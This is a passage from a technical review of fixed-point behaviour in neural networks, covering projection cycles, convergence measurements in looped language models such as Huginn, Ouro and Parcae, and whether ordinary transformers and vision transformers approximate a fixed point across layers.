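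minimize Σᵢ (φᵢ(xᵢ) + ½|xᵢ − y|²)

where the xᵢ are auxiliary states, one for each layer. In the three-layer example, y is 7/3. Small steps make the order of the layers unimportant, so their influences on one another become symmetric.

The networks that worked well were far from this limit. On CIFAR-10, a five-layer loop with 199,000 parameters reached 87.4% accuracy with α = 0.8 and 58.4% with α = 0.01. An ordinary network of the same size reached 82.7%. With α = 0.01, each layer update can shrink distances by at most 1%, so after the network's 20 passes, or 100 layer updates, at least 37% of the original distance to the fixed point remained. The low score therefore doesn't show that having an objective hurts accuracy.

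The separate objectives are still useful for design. Adding a term to Φ is equivalent to adding a layer to the loop, and Xie and colleagues used this to control the learned features. They penalized the squared size of the state, and the average squared size fell from more than 10 under a weak penalty to 0.82 under a strong one. Accuracy peaked at 87.6% with an intermediate penalty.

### Projections onto three or more sets

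The balance condition alone doesn't prove that longer loops lack a common objective, since a cleverer derivation might find one. However, a theorem about projections rules out one general form of such an objective. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, and the projection of a point onto a convex set is the nearest point in that set. Projection is the proximal operator of a function that is zero inside the set and infinite outside it, so repeatedly projecting onto a list of sets in turn is also a loop of proximal operators. In *The difference vectors for convex sets*, Alwadani, Bauschke and colleagues (2020) write the condition for this loop's resting states in the same form as the one Xie and colleagues found.

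If the sets have a point in common, the process converges to such a point under mild conditions. If they don't, it can settle into a cycle that visits one point in each set. For two sets, the points in the cycle are as close together as the sets allow, so the cycle minimizes |y₁ − y₂|. Mathematicians had wondered since the 1960s whether cycles through three or more sets also minimize something. Obvious candidates, such as the total length of the cycle, had failed.

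In 2011, Baillon, Combettes and Cominetti proved in *There is no variational characterization of the cycles* that no single function has the cycles as its minimizers for every choice of sets. Suppose the space has at least two dimensions and there are m ≥ 3 sets. Then for every real-valued function Φ(y₁, …, yₘ), there is an ordered list of nonempty closed convex sets C₁, …, Cₘ whose cycles are not exactly the minimizers of Φ with each yᵢ restricted to Cᵢ.

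To prove this for three sets, consider a cycle in which y₃ is the point of C₃ nearest to y₁, y₂ is the point of C₂ nearest to y₃, and y₁ is the point of C₁ nearest to y₂. Suppose that a suitable Φ exists.

1. Let C₁ contain only the origin and C₂ only a point p at distance 1 from it. Whatever C₃ is, y₃ is then the point of C₃ nearest to the origin. Baillon and colleagues show that this forces Φ(0, p, y₃) to depend only on the distance of y₃ from the origin, except at countably many distances. The same holds with −p in place of p.
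2. Now let C₂ be the segment from −p to p, and let C₃ contain only the point rp, where r is greater than 1 and isn't an exceptional distance. The point of the segment nearest to rp is p, so Φ(0, p, rp) < Φ(0, −p, rp).
3. Replace rp with −rp. The nearest point is now −p, so Φ(0, −p, −rp) < Φ(0, p, −rp).
4. Since rp and −rp are equally far from the origin, Φ(0, −p, rp) = Φ(0, −p, −rp) and Φ(0, p, −rp) = Φ(0, p, rp). Combining these with the two inequalities gives Φ(0, p, rp) < Φ(0, p, rp), which is impossible.

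The contradiction arises because y₂ depends on y₃, while y₃ depends only on y₁. Under a shared objective, the position of y₃ relative to y₂ would have to affect the choice of y₂ but not the choice of y₃.

The theorem excludes even discontinuous functions, but it only rules out a single function that works for all choices of sets. For a particular list of sets that has cycles, a suitable function always exists, such as the distance to the set of cycles. Cycles also have structure. Alwadani and colleagues proved that the gaps between successive points are the same in every cycle for a given list of sets, and gave a formula for them.

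The theorem also implies that no single real-valued coupling term can work for all convex φᵢ in a loop of three or more layers, because the convex functions include the ones that produce projections. With two layers, ½|z₁ − z₂|² works for all convex φ₁ and φ₂. The theorem leaves open whether a coupling term exists for the narrower class of functions that a particular architecture can learn, and whether a given trained network has an informative energy.

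Small steps don't always lead projections to a well-defined solution either. Cominetti, Roshchina and Williamson (2018), in *A counterexample to De Pierro's conjecture*, constructed three sets for which the cycle is unique at every step size but never approaches a limit as the steps shrink. The points that minimize the total squared distance to these sets form a line segment, and as the steps shrink, the cycle keeps moving between heights that correspond to the segment's two ends. This doesn't contradict the result of Xie and colleagues, who assumed that at least one layer is a strict contraction.

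Changing the update can restore an objective. Baillon and colleagues describe a method that updates each point by projecting the average of all the other points onto that point's set. If at least one set is bounded, the points converge to a solution that minimizes the sum of squared distances between all pairs. The averaging replaces P with a symmetric matrix in the balance condition, so the extra term becomes the gradient of that sum, up to a constant factor.

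## Do networks that repeat the same layers settle at a fixed point?

The properties of a fixed point matter for a looped model only if the model's state comes close to one. Most looped language models that researchers have measured settle, at least approximately, but the result depends on the architecture, the training and the measure used.

In 2019, Bai and colleagues presented early evidence of settling to motivate DEQs. They ran two trained, weight-tied networks, a TrellisNet and a transformer, on randomly chosen test passages of 100 to 800 tokens (words or pieces of words). The states of both networks tended to converge as the layers repeated. The transformer's state usually oscillated around the fixed point, and Newton-type solvers found that point much more easily than repeating the layers did. The map −0.9z + 1 behaves similarly. Applied repeatedly from 0, it gives 1, 0.1, 0.91 and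 0.18, and slowly approaches its fixed point near 0.53.

Networks like these normally run for a preset number of layers, such as 60, and rarely go as deep as they did in this test. Both also repeat a single set of weights, so the result isn't evidence about ordinary feedforward networks, whose layers all have different weights.

### Four looped language models

Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped language models for 128 passes in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. Three of them (Huginn, Ouro and Parcae) were trained as looped models from the start. The fourth began as Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary feedforward model from Meta. Other researchers turned its middle layers into a loop and trained it further, a process they call retrofitting.

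| Model | Parameters | Layers in the loop | Typical passes in training | Input injection | Settles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 4 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Retrofitted Llama | 1 billion | 6 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Parcae | 770 million | 6 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Ouro | 1.4 billion | 24 | 4 | No | No |

Blayney and colleagues ran the models on 256 random examples from the test set of GSM8k, a collection of grade-school maths problems. At every layer and pass, they measured the distance between the layer's current state and its state at pass 128. This distance quickly became small in Huginn, Parcae and the retrofitted Llama, but Ouro's state kept drifting.

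The state at pass 128 is only a stand-in for a fixed point. The distance to it is zero at pass 128 for every model, including one that never settles, so the test is how early the distance falls. For the map z + 1, which has no fixed point, the distance is still 64 at pass 64. For 0.5z + 1, starting from 0, it is below 0.002 after ten passes.

An average over many tokens could hide a few that never settle. Huginn's designers had already noticed some tokens whose states kept circling ("orbits") and others whose states kept sliding in one direction ("sliders"). Blayney and colleagues looked for such tokens throughout the GSM8k test set. They counted a token as settled if its state pointed in nearly the same direction as its final state (a cosine similarity of at least 0.95) in at least 90% of the passes they examined.

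By this standard, about 0.02% of Huginn's tokens failed to settle, and almost none of the retrofitted Llama's did. Huginn's share rose to 0.14% when a long description of the model's persona came before each question, but only to 0.05% when meaningless padding replaced the words of that description. The content of the prompt seems to matter as well as its length. Blayney and colleagues chose the thresholds by eye and warn that the exact percentages depend on them, but tokens that failed to settle remained rare under the other settings they tried.

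### A fixed point for every layer

When a loop of several layers settles, each layer still changes the state, but every pass ends with the state back where it began. Suppose layer 1 halves the state z and layer 2 adds 1. A full pass then maps z to 0.5z + 1, which has its fixed point at 2. Once the loop has settled, layer 1 takes the state from 2 to 1 and layer 2 takes it back to 2.

Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point and proved that it occurs whenever the whole loop reaches a fixed point. If running layers 1 to k on the state X gives X back, then running layers 2 to k and then layer 1 on the output of layer 1 gives that output back. The same argument applies to every later layer. In the example, running layer 2 first gives the map 0.5z + 0.5, whose fixed point is 1.

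A test for convergence therefore has to compare each layer's output on one pass with the same layer's output on the next. In the example, comparing each layer's output with the next layer's would show a change of 1 at every step.

A layer that receives nearly the same state on each pass also produces nearly the same attention pattern, meaning the weights each token gives to earlier tokens. Blayney and colleagues proved that the change in the pattern is at most proportional to the change in the state if the states stay bounded. Each layer's attention patterns on the first eight passes closely resembled one another, even in Ouro, whose patterns drifted later.

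Each pass through a settled loop can resemble a pass through an ordinary feedforward model. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention over earlier tokens, and compared the resulting profile with that of a similar model without a loop. The correlation was 0.89 for the retrofitted Llama, 0.81 for Parcae, 0.47 for Ouro and −0.24 for Huginn. The retrofitted Llama's resemblance is unsurprising, because it inherited its layers from a feedforward model. Parcae is better evidence, because it learned a similar sequence of stages while training as a loop. Blayney and colleagues think Huginn differs because its frequent normalization of the state prevents the very large values that these stages seem to depend on.

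### Input injection and normalization

The four models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't show why Ouro drifts. Blayney and colleagues therefore built 12-layer loops with random weights, using the normalization schemes of Huginn, Ouro and the retrofitted models, each with and without input injection. No scheme gave a stable loop without injection. Adding injection made most of the schemes stable, but not Ouro's. In 16-layer loops, some networks that normalize only the input to each operation oscillated even with injection.

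To explain part of this effect, they wrote the update as

zᵢ₊₁ = Azᵢ + Be + R(zᵢ, e)

where e is the input after the prelude, A determines how much of the old state carries over, B brings in the input, and R is the nonlinear contribution of the layers. If R is ignored, the state converges when the spectral radius of A is below 1. Without input injection, A is the identity matrix, whose spectral radius is exactly 1. When a learned matrix mixes the old state with the input, common random starting values put the spectral radius below 1 in wide networks.

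Training didn't undo this. The spectral radius was 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, and 0.45 and 0.52 in two other retrofitted models. Blayney and colleagues also list 0.24 for Huginn, but note that the equation doesn't hold for Huginn or Ouro because both models normalize the state itself.

Even where the equation holds, the spectral radius of A doesn't determine whether the loop converges, because the full Jacobian also includes the effect of R. The map 0.5z + x, written as z + (x − 0.5z), has A = 1 but converges because R cancels half of the old state. The map 0.5z + (0.7z + x) has A = 0.5 but diverges. Blayney and colleagues did compute the eigenvalues of the full Jacobian for some of the untrained networks, and found that injection brought them inside the stable range.

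A training experiment gives stronger evidence that the carry-over matters. Blayney and colleagues replaced A in a 140-million-parameter Parcae model with a single number ρ and trained versions with ρ between 0.25 and 1. The number of passes in training was random, with a mean of 8 and a maximum of 16. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing and perplexity rose when the model ran for more than 16 passes, while both remained steady with ρ = 0.25. The rest of the training recipe was the same, so ρ probably caused the difference.

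### Random and fixed numbers of passes

Training affects settling too. Prairie, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing*, measured the relative change in the state at each pass:

|zᵢ − zᵢ₋₁| / |zᵢ₋₁|

Measured on 1,000 text sequences of 2,048 tokens each, the relative change fell with each pass in Huginn and in Parcae models with 140 million, 370 million, 770 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The largest Parcae model settled more slowly than the others.

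All these models were trained with a number of passes that varied at random. To test whether this mattered, Prairie and colleagues trained new pairs of models at the four Parcae sizes. One model in each pair always made 8 passes in training, and the other made a random number with a mean of 8. Their training losses were nearly identical, but only the models trained with random numbers of passes converged. Prairie and colleagues suggest that when the number of passes varies, the same final layers have to make good predictions from many successive states, which makes those states less likely to drift apart.

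They also tested convergence indirectly. A transformer stores numbers called keys and values for each token so that later tokens can attend to it, and a looped model normally stores a separate set for each pass. If the state has settled, the last set should work for every pass. Using only the last set changed perplexity by at most 0.02 in the models with random numbers of passes, but raised it by 1.3 to 3.1 in the models with a fixed number.

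However, a model can fail this test even if its state settles. Reusing the last set changes the update map, and the new map may have a different fixed point. This happened in the released Parcae models with 770 million and 1.3 billion parameters. They settled both with and without reuse, but the two final states differed by more than 100% of the state's size. In the two smaller models, the difference was less than 2%.

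Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, found that models trained with a fixed number of passes can still settle. They trained models with 5 passes and then ran them for 64. When backpropagation had covered all 5 passes, perplexity rose by more than 25%. When it had been truncated to the last two, perplexity rose by at most 2%, and reusing the last set of keys and values raised it by at most 3%. They conclude that truncated backpropagation is enough to create fixed points.

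This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Prairie and colleagues. Their fixed-pass models also used truncated backpropagation, over the last 4 of 8 passes, but didn't converge. The shorter window or the different architecture may explain the discrepancy. The two groups also measured different things, and a steady perplexity is only indirect evidence of a steady state. Training the same architecture with several window lengths and measuring the state directly would help settle the question.

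Training with a random number of passes can also make a model settle in an uninteresting way. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, Kolokolov (2026) trained small transformers in which a learned gate between 0 and 1 scales the update from each extra pass. When the number of passes in training ranged from 1 to 6, most gates fell to between 0.1 and 0.5. The first pass had to produce a usable prediction by itself, so the later passes made only small corrections.

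When the number of passes ranged from 2 to 4, the gates mostly stayed between 0.5 and 1. The second pass turned the state about five times as far as in the other model, measured by cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity), but later changes shrank with each pass. A loop can therefore settle even when its extra passes change the state substantially. These models have fewer than 70 million parameters, and Kolokolov doesn't claim that the results hold for larger ones.

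### Tokens settle at different depths

Each token in a passage has its own part of the state, and some parts settle sooner than others. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* measured this in a model with 57 million parameters, trained with a random number of passes, typically 8. It used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a token's predictions on successive passes, which is zero when the two probability distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. It counted a token as still moving if the divergence was above 0.001.

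| Pass | Mean KL divergence from the previous pass | Tokens still moving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | Nearly all |
| 8 | 0.00054 | About 10% |
| 16 | 0.0000085 | 0.1% |

The median token had settled by pass 6. Spaces and line breaks tended to settle first and content words last. The changes in the state shrank along with the changes in the predictions, so the predictions didn't settle merely because the output layers were insensitive to changes in the state.

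Because most tokens settle early, a model can stop updating them while it continues with the rest. Freezing each token once its predictions stopped changing took an average of 4.94 passes per token and gave the same loss as running eight passes on every token. The test program didn't run faster, because it still computed every pass and discarded the results for frozen tokens.

Huang and colleagues found similar variation in Huginn. They counted a token as settled once its relative change stayed below 2% for the rest of the run. Tokens late in a passage often settled before earlier ones, and the correlation between a token's position and the pass at which it settled was only 0.14. This is slightly surprising, because each token attends to the tokens before it. Apparently, a token can approximately settle while the states of those earlier tokens are still changing.

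### How measures create or hide convergence

The most direct measure of settling is the size of each step, called the fixed-point residual. But the residual can shrink toward zero even if the state never settles. For example, the map z + e⁻ᶻ has no fixed point, because e⁻ᶻ is always positive. Starting from 0, the state reaches 4.6 after 100 passes, and each further pass moves it by less than 0.01. Yet it reaches 6.9 after 1,000 passes and keeps rising without limit.

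Ouro shows a similar pattern. Blayney and colleagues found that its steps shrank to a low level, but its distance from the state at pass 128 showed that it kept drifting. In the example, the step at pass 64 is only 0.015, but the state is still 0.67 away from the state at pass 128. Slow drift is easier to detect from the distance to a much later state than from the size of a single step.

Dividing the step by the size of the state can also make a state that grows without limit look settled. Under the map z + 1, every step has size 1, but the relative change falls below 2% after about 50 passes because the state keeps growing, so it would count as settled by the threshold that Huang and colleagues used. Their result for Huginn doesn't have this problem, because normalization stops Huginn's state from growing without limit.

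Cosine similarity ignores the lengths of the vectors it compares. Suppose the state starts at (0, 1) and each pass adds 1 to its first component, giving (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and so on. Its direction approaches that of (1, 0), so the cosine similarity between successive states approaches 1, even though the state still moves by 1 on every pass. Blayney and colleagues found this false convergence in untrained networks that had no input injection and normalized only the inputs to their layers.

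Ignoring size can still be reasonable. In many transformers, including Kolokolov's, each operation normalizes the state before reading it, so only the direction affects what the operation computes. Kolokolov found that in a model trained with exactly two passes, the direction steadied while the norm (the length of the state vector) grew by about 9% per pass. The two effects combine as

(relative change)² ≈ (growth in norm)² + 2 × (cosine distance)

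At the sixth pass, the norm grew by 8.9% and the cosine distance was 0.0031, which gives a relative change of about 12%. The cosine distance had fallen most of the way to zero by then, but the relative change can't fall below 8.9% while the norm grows at that rate.

The table compares this model with the one trained on 2 to 4 passes. Each model has six blocks, and each block repeats before the next one begins. The first four rows are averages over the blocks.

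| Measure | Trained on 2 passes: pass 2 | Pass 6 | Trained on 2 to 4 passes: pass 2 | Pass 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance from previous pass | 0.020 | 0.003 | 0.017 | 0.002 |
| Relative change | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Growth in norm | 9.4% | 8.9% | 8.9% | 6.7% |
| KL divergence from previous pass | 0.085 | 0.017 | 0.070 | 0.013 |
| Validation loss | 2.92 | 3.75 | 2.93 | 2.93 |

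The first four rows are similar for the two models, but the loss rises sharply in only one of them. Kolokolov says that the direction of the two-pass model settles towards a state that its output layer never received in training. He recommends basing the rule for stopping the loop on the change in predictions, or the loss itself, instead of the change in the state. The table supports using the loss more than it supports using the change in predictions, since the KL divergences at pass 6 are nearly the same.

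Strictly speaking, neither model has reached a fixed point, because the norm of its state is still growing. One could instead define the state as a direction alone and ask whether the direction reaches a fixed point. This definition is sensible for these models, but it has to be stated because it changes whether the same network counts as having reached a fixed point.

Whether a network counts as settled also depends on the threshold. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (2026) describes a trained model that gives useful answers after a limited number of passes without reaching a fixed point. The paper counts a fixed point as verified only if the relative change is below one billionth. A threshold of 2% is 20 million times looser. Prairie and colleagues ran their models in a 16-bit number format that keeps only two or three significant digits, so their measurements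 couldn't have met the one-billionth threshold even if the states had settled completely.

Some measures are uninformative after a loop has settled. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) examined 64 small looped transformers that had learned their training tasks perfectly but whose accuracy on longer problems ranged from 0% to 100%. In the 50 models that solved enough of the longer problems to test, skipping one late pass never made a correct answer wrong. The similarity between late passes was unrelated to accuracy on longer problems. At a fixed point, another pass changes nothing, so these results follow from settling alone. To learn how a looped model computes its answer, researchers have to examine the passes before it settles.

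All of these measures also follow a run from one starting state, so they can't show that the model is path independent.

### More passes than in training

If a loop has settled, extra passes barely change its state, so its output should barely change either. In *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers*, for example, the model's loss fell from 3.80 after one pass to 3.20 after eight, and was still 3.20 after 32. Blayney and colleagues cite earlier results in which Huginn's performance stayed level or improved when run for more passes than in training, while Ouro's declined. They also found that Ouro's attention patterns moved away from those of its trained passes.

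Drifting is harmful because the final layers were trained only on the states that occurred in training. In a smaller experiment, *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* compared two models trained on children's stories, one with four passes and the other with a random number of passes. The four-pass model's loss rose from 1.97 after four passes to 2.50 after sixteen, while the other model's loss stayed at about 1.88.

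Extra passes can still make the output worse when a network settles. In the scalar example, further passes move the three-pass looped model from its trained answer of 1.75 towards the fixed point at 2. Kolokolov's two-pass model seems to have failed in this way. Two training runs agreed to within 0.003 after two passes, but after six passes the loss was 4.06 in one and 3.43 in the other. Training had controlled only the state after two passes.

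Training on a wider range of passes reduces this problem. Kolokolov's model trained on 2 to 4 passes had its lowest loss, 2.91, after three passes and a loss of 2.95 after eight, but it did much worse after one, with a loss of 4.60. The model trained on 1 to 6 passes had a loss of 3.00 after one pass and between 2.92 and 2.93 from two passes to eight. Huang and colleagues found a related trade-off. Their model trained on exactly 5 passes predicted best at 5 and much worse at other numbers, while training on a random number of passes made the results steadier but slightly worse at 5.

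A loss that stops improving doesn't show that the state has settled. *ARLoop* (2026) tested a looped transformer trained with at most four passes. Each pass has its own learned parameters for combining the results of earlier passes. The researchers trained new ones for passes five to eight, but perplexity didn't improve beyond the fourth pass. Because these parameters differ between passes, the model doesn't apply exactly the same map each time, and there may be no single fixed point for it to approach.

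## Do ordinary networks with different layers approximate a fixed point?

Most neural networks aren't looped, so they have no single update map whose fixed point the state could approach. Kolter's construction gives any feedforward network such a map by joining the states of all its layers into one long state. Training determines whether successive layers act like repeated applications of one map and whether the state converges.

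### One map for all the layers

Take a network with three layers, each of which outputs a single number:

h₁ = 2x, h₂ = h₁ + 1, h₃ = 3h₂

With x = 1, the layers give 2, 3 and 9. The joint update map replaces the long state (h₁, h₂, h₃) with (2x, h₁ + 1, 3h₂), using the old values of h₁ and h₂.

| Sweeps | State, starting from (0, 0, 0) | State, starting from (100, −5, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0, 0) | (100, −5, 7) |
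| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (2, 101, −15) |
| 2 | (2, 3, 3) | (2, 3, 303) |
| 3 | (2, 3, 9) | (2, 3, 9) |

The first component is correct after one sweep because it depends only on the input. The second is correct after two sweeps and the third after three, so the starting state doesn't affect the result. The map isn't a contraction in the usual distance, because in the second run the distance to (2, 3, 9) grows from 98 to 294 before it drops to zero.

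The Jacobian J of this map has only two nonzero entries, 1 and 3, and both lie below the diagonal. All its eigenvalues are therefore zero, and J³ = 0, so the Neumann series stops after three terms:

(I − J)⁻¹ = I + J + J²

These terms give derivatives of 1 for h₁, 1 for h₂ and 3 for h₃ with respect to the weight in the first layer. Backpropagation gives the same derivatives, because for a feedforward network implicit differentiation is the same calculation in different notation.

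Further sweeps leave this fixed point unchanged, but the values in successive layers, 2, 3 and 9, are not converging. The construction is also a problem for any definition of optimization that requires only convergence from many starting states, because every feedforward network would meet that definition.

### Evaluating all the layers in parallel

The construction can make a network faster to evaluate. Computers normally evaluate layers one after another, which leaves parallel hardware idle. In *Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving*, Song, Meng and colleagues (2020) treated the layers as a system of equations and updated all of them at once in repeated sweeps, as in the table. They proved that a network with T layers reaches its exact output after at most T sweeps from any starting state. With enough processors, and layers that take equally long,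 each sweep takes about as long as one layer, so the method saves time when the state is accurate enough in fewer than T sweeps.

The method made image generation 26 times faster for one model that generates images one component at a time, and between 2.1 and 6.5 times faster for another. In a simulation, it made DenseNet, an image classifier in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier ones, 2.1 times faster. It helped less with residual networks, where each layer builds mainly on the one before.

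Fast convergence of the sweeps shows that the layers depend only weakly on one another, but not that their values approach a fixed point. For example, if h₁ = x, h₂ = 2x and h₃ = 3x, one sweep gives every layer's exact value, even though the values keep rising from layer to layer.

### Small changes in late layers

To find out whether the layers themselves settle, researchers have to follow the state from one layer to the next. In most current language models, a layer adds its contribution to the state instead of replacing it:

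zₗ₊₁ = zₗ + uₗ

Each layer computes its contribution uₗ from a normalized copy of zₗ, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Before training, the contributions of all layers have about the same expected size. The sum grows with depth, so each new contribution is smaller relative to it.

This growth alone can look like convergence. Suppose the state starts at zero and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the earlier ones. After ℓ layers, the state has length √ℓ. The 80th layer changes the state by only 11% of its length, and the cosine similarity between the states before and after it is 0.994. Yet the state does not converge, because its direction turns by 45 degrees between layers 40 and 80 and would turn by 45 degrees again between layers 80 and 160.

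Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured each layer's contribution to the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B, a feedforward language model with 80 layers. They mostly used ten random maths problems from GSM8K. The residual stream grew rapidly, as expected. A network could compensate for this growth by learning larger weights in its later layers, but most training recipes discourage large weights.

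The size of the contributions relative to the state was fairly steady through the first half of the network and dropped sharply near the middle. Accumulation can't fully explain the sharp drop, since in the example above the relative change declines smoothly. The contributions also changed direction at about the same depth. Through much of the first half they tended to point against the current state, which removes information from it, while in the second half they tended to reinforce it.

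In the last few layers, however, the contributions grew again. If the state were converging to a fixed point, it would change least in these layers.

Csordás and colleagues also examined what the model would predict if it stopped early, using the logit lens, which applies the final normalization and output layer to an intermediate state. From about the middle of the network, these early predictions moved towards the final one, and their five most likely tokens increasingly overlapped with the final five. They concluded that the second half mainly refines the distribution over next tokens. This is good evidence of gradual refinement but weaker evidence of a fixed point, because the early predictions are compared with the model's own final prediction. The difference must reach zero at the last layer in any network, including one whose prediction would change if it had more layers.

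Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers because its designers chose that number, and no rule determines what the weights of an 81st would be. Researchers therefore can't run it for longer to see whether its state stays the same, as they can with a looped model. If layer 80 of a feedforward network changes the state only slightly, that shows only that layer 80 nearly preserves that state, and another layer might change it a lot.

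Comparing models of different depths is a less direct test. If layers acted like repeated applications of one convergent map, a deeper network would go through the same early states as a shallower one and spend its extra layers near the fixed point. Layer 10 of a 40-layer network would then correspond to layer 10 of a 20-layer network. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so layer 10 of 40 would correspond to layer 5 of 20 rather than layer 10.

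The deeper model seems to spread the same computation over more layers, in smaller steps. This is closer to a neural differential equation run to a set final time than to an iteration run until it settles. The comparison covers only one pair of models, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers are extra passes near a fixed point.

Harder problems also didn't seem to need more layers. Csordás and colleagues measured how strongly each layer affected later tokens, using 20 examples for each difficulty level in a maths dataset and for each number of steps in a set of multi-step questions. The typical depth of the influential layers didn't change with difficulty. In looped models, by contrast, some tokens take more passes to settle than others. The result for ordinary models may partly reflect their training, because small transformers that the researchers trained from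 scratch on maths problems did use later layers for later steps.

### Skipping and swapping layers

Once a loop has settled, removing a pass makes no difference, so skipping a layer is a useful test of whether an ordinary network has settled. Csordás and colleagues skipped individual layers of Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the contributions of the later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the layers above it, and almost none on the processing of later tokens. But it changed the prediction for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. So the state hasn't settled in the respect that matters most for the prediction.

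If the layers were converging rapidly to a fixed point, skipping one would have a larger effect on later layers. Under the map 0.5z + 1, starting from 0, successive passes add 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. If we skip the second pass, the third starts from 1 instead of 1.5 and adds 0.5 instead of 0.25. Every later contribution also doubles, because the remaining passes make up for the missing one. For the map cz + 1 with c between 0 and 1, skipping a pass makes later contributions 1/c times as large. When c = 0.95, they grow by only about 5%. Late layers whose contributions barely change after a skip are therefore either converging very slowly or adding their contributions more or less independently, and Csordás and colleagues favour the second explanation.

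*Transformer Dynamics* (2025) gives some evidence of self-correction. The researchers moved a language model's state to a different point at one layer and compared its later path with the usual one. States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 partly returned to the usual path. States displaced at the very start often ended far from it, and those displaced at the penultimate layer, 31, recovered even less, which is unsurprising because very few layers remained to correct them. The recovery from the middle layers is more informative, but a path can attract nearby states without leading to a fixed point. For example, the map that takes z to 0.5z + t on pass t draws all starting states toward the same path, which rises forever.

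Swapping two neighbouring layers tests whether they do the same thing, because exchanging identical layers would have no effect. Csordás and colleagues cite earlier studies in which skipping a single layer or swapping two neighbours did little harm to language models, except near the beginning and end of the network. In another study they cite, removing half of a model's layers caused little loss on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but a larger loss on maths.

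Two different layers can be swapped with little effect if each makes only a small change. For example, multiplying 1 by 1.1 and then adding 0.1 gives 1.2, while the opposite order gives 1.21. Each operation changes the number by about 0.1, but swapping them changes the result by only 0.01. The two operations have no fixed point in common, since multiplying by 1.1 leaves only 0 unchanged and adding 0.1 changes every number. We would therefore expect layers that make small changes to tolerate swapping whether or not they share a fixed point.

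### A few repeated blocks in vision transformers

The best evidence that different layers can act like one map comes from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process each patch as a token. In *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025) compared the states at every pair of layers and found that the layers fall into a few consecutive groups with similar states. Similar states don't show that the layers perform the same operation, so the researchers trained a substitute network, with one weight-tied block for each group, to reproduce the original network's state at every layer, not only its final output.

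The substitute for DINOv2, a widely used image model, reached 96% of the original's accuracy on ImageNet with two blocks and 98% with three. In tests on CIFAR-100, a smaller image dataset, grouping layers by similarity often gave clearly better accuracy than grouping them at random. In DINOv2 itself, replacing a layer with another from the same group preserved accuracy, while replacing it with one from a different group made the model collapse. Small contributions from individual layers wouldn't alone explain that difference, so layers in the same group do seem to have similar functions.

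Training affects how similar the layers become. Jacobs and colleagues trained vision transformers with different amounts of stochastic depth, a technique that skips each layer at random with a set probability. More skipping made the layers more alike and the weight-tied substitutes more accurate, up to the point where training broke down. Training looped models with a random number of passes has a similar effect.

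However, *One Block, Multiple Depths* (2026) points out that the substitutes still need several different blocks and perform worse than the networks they imitate. They were also trained using the original networks' intermediate states, so their success shows only that a repeated block can approximate those states, and the original networks may not contain one.

Repeating a block doesn't imply that the state settles at a fixed point either. Each block in the substitute runs a set number of times, and then the next block moves the state somewhere else. Only the last group of layers could be approaching a state that the rest of the network leaves unchanged.

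Jacobs and colleagues report signs of convergence towards a fixed point. Late in the network, the direction of the state converged towards regions that depended on the image's class, the network tended to correct small disturbances, and the updates became confined to a few directions. The tokens for image patches moved together and quickly approached their average direction. But the class token, which collects information about the whole image and is the most useful part of the state for classification, turned sharply in the late layers. It was among the last parts to stop moving, if it stopped at all.

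The activations of an ordinary network more plausibly converge to regions that depend on the class than to a single point. An ordinary network has no input injection, so if all its layers acted like one contraction, the activations for every image would move towards the same fixed point. The late layers could instead act like a map with several stable fixed points, such as tanh(2z), or the network could end before the differences between inputs disappear. Measurements within a network of limited depth may not distinguish these possibilities.

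### Applying a whole model repeatedly

Researchers can also create a loop by feeding a trained model's output back into it. Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, did this mainly with autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it. The loop is natural for these networks because the output has the same form as the input. Training minimizes

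|x − F(x)|²

where F is the whole network. This is the squared fixed-point residual of F at the training examples, so a good autoencoder nearly preserves them by design. That doesn't make them attracting, since iteration can still move away from a fixed point. Fumero and colleagues argue that small weights, a narrow middle layer and training on distorted inputs all encourage attraction.

Before training, one autoencoder reached the same fixed point from every starting state, and the number of distinct fixed points grew as it learned. In a pretrained image autoencoder tested on 2,000 pictures, the change on each pass approached zero exponentially.

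Fumero and colleagues also tested two language models, Qwen3-0.6B and SmolLM2-1.7B, in an experiment they describe as preliminary. They fed the state after the last layer back into the first layer 300 times on 1,000 text samples. The changes between passes shrank and the length of the state remained bounded. The results were less clear for two image encoders with attached decoders. The changes in the encoded state levelled off around pass 150, so the state may have kept moving within a region instead of settling at a single point.

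A feedforward model normally applies its final normalization once, after the last layer. Blayney and colleagues point out that these experiments on pretrained models included that normalization inside the loop, which explains why the state stayed bounded. In their own comparable networks, which were untrained and had no such step, the state kept growing.

Moving the normalization into the loop can create a fixed point. If each pass adds 1 to the first component of a state that starts at (0, 1), the state never settles. If each pass also rescales the result to length 1, the state moves through (0.71, 0.71), (0.92, 0.38) and (0.98, 0.20) toward (1, 0), because each pass halves its angle to that direction. The rescaled process converges, but it is a different process from the one without rescaling.

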